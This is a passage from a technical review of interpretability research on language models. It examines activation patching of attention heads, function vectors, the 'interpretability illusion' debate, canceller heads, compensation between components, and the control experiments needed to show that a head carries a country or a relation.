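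These experiments fit the idea that Gemma 2's bridge heads have little influence in two-example geography puzzles because the prompt has not established the rule. If that idea is right, patching in a country should work better when a second patch supplies the rule from a 20-shot prompt.

### Rules and relations in other networks

Other networks can solve the same kind of puzzle differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, which passed both a patching test and a similarity test, but had no separate induction and retrieval heads. Instead, the residual stream at the final position held the last two words in separate subspaces, and later layers rotated these subspaces, depending on the rule, so that the right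 word determined the output.

Whether the networks developed abstract roles depended on the training data. Li and Webb tested for these roles by subtracting the average vector for one role, adding the average for the other, and counting how often the network switched rules. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules to learn, networks answered new sequences correctly but switched rules only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when there were ten rules. In another experiment, where every word had the same role throughout training, accuracy on similar sequences was nearly perfect, but the intervention almost never switched the rule. Networks can therefore reach the right answers without an abstract representation if the training data allow a simpler method.

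Models that process images also show some evidence of relation heads. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed a model two sample images with a shared pattern, such as small, large, small. The model had to choose between an image with the same pattern but new shapes and one with familiar objects in a different pattern. In Gemma 4 26B, a head in layer 28 had the strongest effect in favour of the relation, and one in layer 12 had the strongest effect in favour of the objects.

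To find these heads, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt with the two choices in the opposite order. This also changed the right answer from A to B, so a head that only wrote the answer's letter would have scored highly too. But removing the three strongest relation heads also did more harm than removing random heads on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The answers to these puzzles are coloured grids, so heads that only wrote letters would not explain this result. With the three heads removed, the model chose images no better than chance when it answered directly, but it chose correctly every time when it reasoned in writing first.

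### Why bridge heads may look different

Gemma 2's bridge heads can change the model's answer, and their outputs also group by country. Few of the heads for word relations do both so clearly. This difference may not be real. Hong and colleagues varied the kind of item and the kind of answer, but every geography prompt was an English list of pairs, and function-vector heads also look consistent within one format. If the bridge heads wrote a very different vector for Italy in a multiple-choice version of these prompts, they would resemble the heads for relations.

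The way researchers measure similarity may also make the split look sharper than it is. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task. When the vectors worked for a task, they usually worked almost as well in a different wording. The cosine similarity between the vectors from two wordings barely predicted how well they would transfer. After accounting for the task, it explained at most a further 1.1 per cent of the variation. Two nearly orthogonal vectors can therefore have similar effects, as the patches from multiple-choice into open-ended prompts also suggest. But Nadaf's vectors came from the whole residual stream, not from selected heads, and every wording named or hinted at the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the recipient prompts already pointed to the relation that the vector was meant to supply.

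The recipient prompts in the other experiments differ in a similar way. In the geography puzzles, the recipient's examples are intact and the patch changes only the country. The AIE instead measures whether a head can restore a relation after the researchers destroyed it in the recipient prompt. Concept vectors seem unable to do this. Patching concept heads from an antonym prompt into an intact synonym prompt would be a fairer comparison with the bridge heads.

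Models may also need to handle countries and relations differently. Later layers can use the same representation of Italy whether the answer is a capital or a calling code. But a relation has to lead to an action, such as producing an English word, a French word or an opening bracket, and the right action depends on the format. Heads that help start this action may have to combine the relation with the format. Gemma 2's output-type heads fit this idea, since their outputs depend on the kind of answer the prompt requires.

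The variety of the training data could also contribute. In Li and Webb's networks, more varied data led to more abstract representations. Ordinary text mentions Italy in many contexts, which could favour one reusable representation, while multiple-choice questions about antonyms are rarer and more uniform. This is only a conjecture, because Li and Webb's networks learned from artificial sequences and the experiments on large models didn't vary the training data.

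## When can a successful patch mislead?

A patch can make the predicted answer more likely without carrying the concept researchers had in mind. For example, it may bring over the donor's general context or activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Control experiments can separate these explanations, but each explanation needs a different control.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

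Suppose a head seems to matter when a model adds or subtracts hours, as in "What time is it 3 hours before 9:00?" Researchers can collect four kinds of evidence about it:

| Evidence | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head's output | The model relies on the head for this task |
| Readability | Train a classifier to tell addition from subtraction in the output | The information is there |
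| Repair | Remove the output everywhere, then restore it at some positions | The head's work at those positions matters |
| Transfer | Copy the output into a prompt that asks for the other operation | The output carries the operation, if control patches do less |

A head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, as the first head of the first layer did in a 2026 experiment on a Qwen model. Restoring the head's output over the second half of the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it. Copying its output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

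That looks like a transferred operation. But the rise was 1.338 when the donor asked for the same operation as the recipient and differed only in its context. The part of the effect that depends on the operation is the difference between the two:

specific effect = 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129

So the change of operation explains none of the rise. Even impossible answers became more likely, which suggests that the patch carried general context from the donor. This makes sense for a head in the first layer, which can only mix the vectors of individual tokens because no earlier layer has processed them.

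The second donor is a matched control, a patch that removes the feature of interest but keeps another possible cause of the effect. Another matched control uses a donor with the same answer as the recipient but a different operation. If this patch has a similar effect, the original one may have carried an answer or general context. A random vector of the same size shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have.

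None of the heads tested in the experiment's three models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, transferred an operation cleanly. In a Llama model, one head repaired all the damage on questions about whether a number is odd, even or prime, but copying its output changed the log-probability of the donor's answer by only 0.001. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

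These failures are weak evidence that heads never carry an operation. The experiment included a function vector already known to work, to check that the method could detect a transfer. The vector raised success from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The method might therefore miss a real signal that is too weak to override the recipient prompt's instructions. The patches on Gemma 2 often overcame a similar obstacle, since each recipient prompt already pointed to a country of its own.

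### Switching on an unused pathway

Replacing only part of a vector can create a signal that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third number carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

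Suppose the donor input is 5, the recipient input is 1, and we patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The patch adds half the difference in h₁ to each of h₁ and h₂, which turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's value, even though the patch didn't change h₃. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the input.

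Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction that, when swapped, would make the model treat the two names as if they had appeared in the opposite order. They did this in an MLP that contributes little to the task and in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's lead that each patch removed. At 100 per cent, the two names are level on average.

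| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means that the three heads that copy the name cannot read it, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole vector slightly helps the right answer. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because they compress many hidden values into a shorter output. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 values become 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

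Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part too. They point out that h₃, the good direction in the tiny network, also fails the test, because the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 when h₃'s disconnected part is removed.

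This example doesn't settle the matter. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which is better than the good direction's result. If we rescale what remains of each direction to unit length, as an ordinary patch along a direction requires, both give 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. Because the network has only one output, only one direction affects the later computation, so the test cannot distinguish the two candidates.

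Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP result is too weak to count as a discovery, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. A patch can remove a large share of the lead while barely changing the probabilities. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the share of the lead removed because several components often share a signal, and three patches that each remove half of the lead could together change the answer.

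Both points about measurement are fair, but the comparison with the whole-vector patch still counts against the MLP direction. If the MLP normally supplied the order of the names, replacing the whole vector should have moved the model towards the other name. The two groups also agree that the signal is in the residual stream after layer 8, where both found a direction that changed most answers when swapped (70 per cent in one study and 74.8 per cent in the other).

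In their work on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that training on one pair may find a direction that only produces the donor's answer, and recommend training on many examples and testing on others. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary nearly independently of each other, without training on the effect of a patch. Combining parts from two prompts is then less likely to produce an abnormal vector.

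Hong and colleagues replace a head's whole output with a donor vector that they didn't train to have any effect. An unscaled patch is therefore a vector that the two heads really produce, which makes this problem much less likely than with a trained direction. It can still occur because the two heads supply only part of their layer's output. If another head normally cancels their contribution, patching the pair alone would produce an effect that is ordinarily absent from the model.

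### Heads that work against the answer

Cancellation of this kind occurs among heads that respond to worked examples. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three small Pythia models on prompts that label pairs of digits A or B according to a hidden rule, such as answering A if the digits add up to more than 7. Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the labels in the examples, then used patches between prompts with different rules to sort them into writers, which support the right label, and cancellers, which suppress it.

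Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts. With one family of rules, this had the following effects on the smallest model:

| Heads removed | Change in the right label's lead (log-probability) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6% |
| Writers | −0.25 | 49.4% |
| Cancellers | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.00 | 57.6% |

Someone who removed both groups together and looked only at the lead would conclude that these heads hardly matter. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three models and two families of rules. Before the removal, though, the models were right only slightly more than half the time, so cancellers might behave differently in a model that has mastered its task.

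The same heads can also help with another task. When Wang removed the table's cancellers from the model and ran it on antonym prompts, the logit of the right answer fell by 1.56. "Canceller" therefore describes a head's role in one task, and a patching score from city puzzles may not describe its role in others. Wang also selected heads differently from the usual method for function vectors, so the two methods may pick different heads.

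Opposing heads are most likely to have affected the search for bridge heads in Gemma 2. Hong and colleagues patched neighbouring heads in pairs, so the search may have missed heads whose opposite effects cancelled and left the pair with a score close to zero. Such cancellation could not have produced the large effect of (24,30;31), although one of these two heads may contribute more than the pair's score suggests.

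### Other components compensate

Removing or replacing a head can change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer compensated. It also reports that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could have taught it to cope with missing parts.

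Later heads can compensate for a change to earlier ones, which can make an important head look dispensable in an ablation and can also make a patch fail. After heads 30 and 31 have written "Switzerland" into the Birmingham prompt, later heads can still read "Birmingham" and add the United Kingdom back. The two heads may therefore have carried the right country even if the patch doesn't bring Bern into the top ten.

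Compensation is a less plausible explanation for a successful patch. Nothing in the recipient prompt points to Switzerland, so a component that restores what the patch removed would make the model more likely to answer London, not Bern.

### Averages can hide what happens on each prompt

An average score may not reflect how often the answer changes. In one of Wang's experiments, removing both groups of heads reduced the correct label's average lead by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. A few large falls in the lead can outweigh many small rises, even if only the small rises change answers.

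The logit variation used for Gemma 2 has the same limitation, because Hong and colleagues average over prompts before calculating it. Their rank figures are more informative, but a success rate of 66 per cent could mean that the patch works about two thirds of the time for every country, or that it works nearly always for some countries and rarely for others. Separate results for each country would show which is true, but with only about 100 prompts for more than 40 countries, each country appears too seldom to provide them.

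Researchers can also exaggerate an effect by measuring heads on the same prompts they used to choose them. Wang used separate prompts to select heads, assign their roles and measure the result. Hong and colleagues describe no such split. However, (24,30;31) had strong effects across many combinations of question and answer types, which would be unlikely if it had only looked strong by chance in one of them.

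### Results differ between models

A method that works in one model may fail in another of similar size. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation. They used up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They added each vector to prompts without examples and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five worked examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task exceeded two thresholds.

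| Vector | More than half of five-example accuracy | More than 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers kept the best result from all the layers they tried. For the second row, they also varied the number of heads and the strength of the vector. They found no difference in architecture that explained why the vectors worked in some models and not in others.

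The number of heads needed also varied widely. In Mistral 7B, a function vector for naming a country's capital had little effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Hong and colleagues needed only two heads to change many answers in Gemma-2-27B. The two results aren't fully comparable, because a function vector has to supply the whole task, while the Gemma patch only has to change the country. Still, other models may not concentrate information about a country in just two heads.

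### The controls in the Gemma 2 experiments

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports several controls. The donors had a different answer type, so the patch probably doesn't just copy an answer, and the wrong-type check strengthens this conclusion. Patching most other heads in the same way had little effect, so disturbing an arbitrary head is not enough. Unscaled patches also brought the type-corrected capital into the top ten on most prompts, so the effect doesn't depend on vectors longer than the heads' normal outputs, although scaling improved some of the other results.

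The ranks make it unlikely that this patch carried only general context, as the patch in the Qwen experiment did. Suppose the patch made capitals more likely but contained no information about the donor's country. If donors are spread evenly over 40 countries, the donor's capital could come first on only about 2.5 per cent of prompts and reach the top ten on at most 25 per cent. This holds even if the model prefers famous capitals, because the donor's country changes from prompt to prompt. With university donors and city recipients, the donor's capital came first on over 40 per cent of prompts and reached the top ten on at least 73 per cent, so the patch must have carried something specific to the donor.

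These results don't show how much of London's fall comes from the change of country. Researchers could separate this from the patch's other effects by using a donor about the same country as the recipient. For example, the donor could be about the calling code of the country of the University of Leeds, and the recipient about the capital of the country of Birmingham. The type-corrected answer would then also be London, so the researchers would have to measure London's lead over a fixed alternative, such as Bern.

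In an invented example, a Swiss donor lowers this lead from 6 to −1.5, a drop of 7.5 points. If the British donor lowers it only to 5.5, 7 of the 7.5 points depend on the country. If the British donor lowers it to 2, only 3.5 points depend on the country, and the other 4 come from something else about the donor prompt or from general damage.

Hong and colleagues ran a similar experiment to find output-type heads, in which both prompts had the same country, but they report no separate figure for (24,30;31). A figure close to zero would be good evidence that this pair carries little information about the kind of answer. The similarity map also suggests this, but cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the patches could still differ in strength.

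A control patch using a random vector of the same size is also missing. This control matters because a large enough disturbance can sometimes produce the intended change by accident. In a small network trained to add and subtract, a patch meant to switch the operation succeeded in 94 per cent of cases, but the most effective random patch of the same size also succeeded in 33 per cent. That network had only two operations. A random vector is much less likely to make Bern the top answer out of a whole vocabulary, although it could easily reduce London's lead.

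A vector for a third country would be a stricter control, because it would resemble what the heads normally write. The researchers could take the pair's output for Spain and rescale it to the length of the Swiss vector. They could also run a simpler version without new patches, by checking how every other capital ranks after each existing patch.

| Control patch | Expected result if the heads carry the country | Result that would count against this |
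|---|---|---|
| Same country, different question and answer types | London keeps its lead | London's lead falls almost as much as with a Swiss donor |
| Random vector of the same length | Bern stays in the hundreds or thousands | Bern moves close to the top ten |
| Spanish vector of the same length | Madrid rises much more than Bern | Madrid and Bern rise equally |

When a patch is scaled, its control vectors should be scaled by the same amount. Otherwise, a patch at twice its normal strength could have a larger effect than its control just because it is stronger.

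The Gemma 2 experiments provide evidence of transfer, and the similarity map suggests that the country can also be read from the heads' output. The experiments didn't test for the other two kinds of evidence, necessity and repair.

To test necessity, researchers could replace the output of (24,30;31) in ordinary capital puzzles with its average over many countries. A large fall in accuracy would show that the model relies on the pair. A small fall would be ambiguous because (35,22;23) or other heads might compensate, so the researchers would also need to check whether those heads' outputs changed. In a repair test, they could remove the pair's output at every position and then restore it only at the final comma. If accuracy fell and then recovered, this would show that it depends on the pair's output at that comma.
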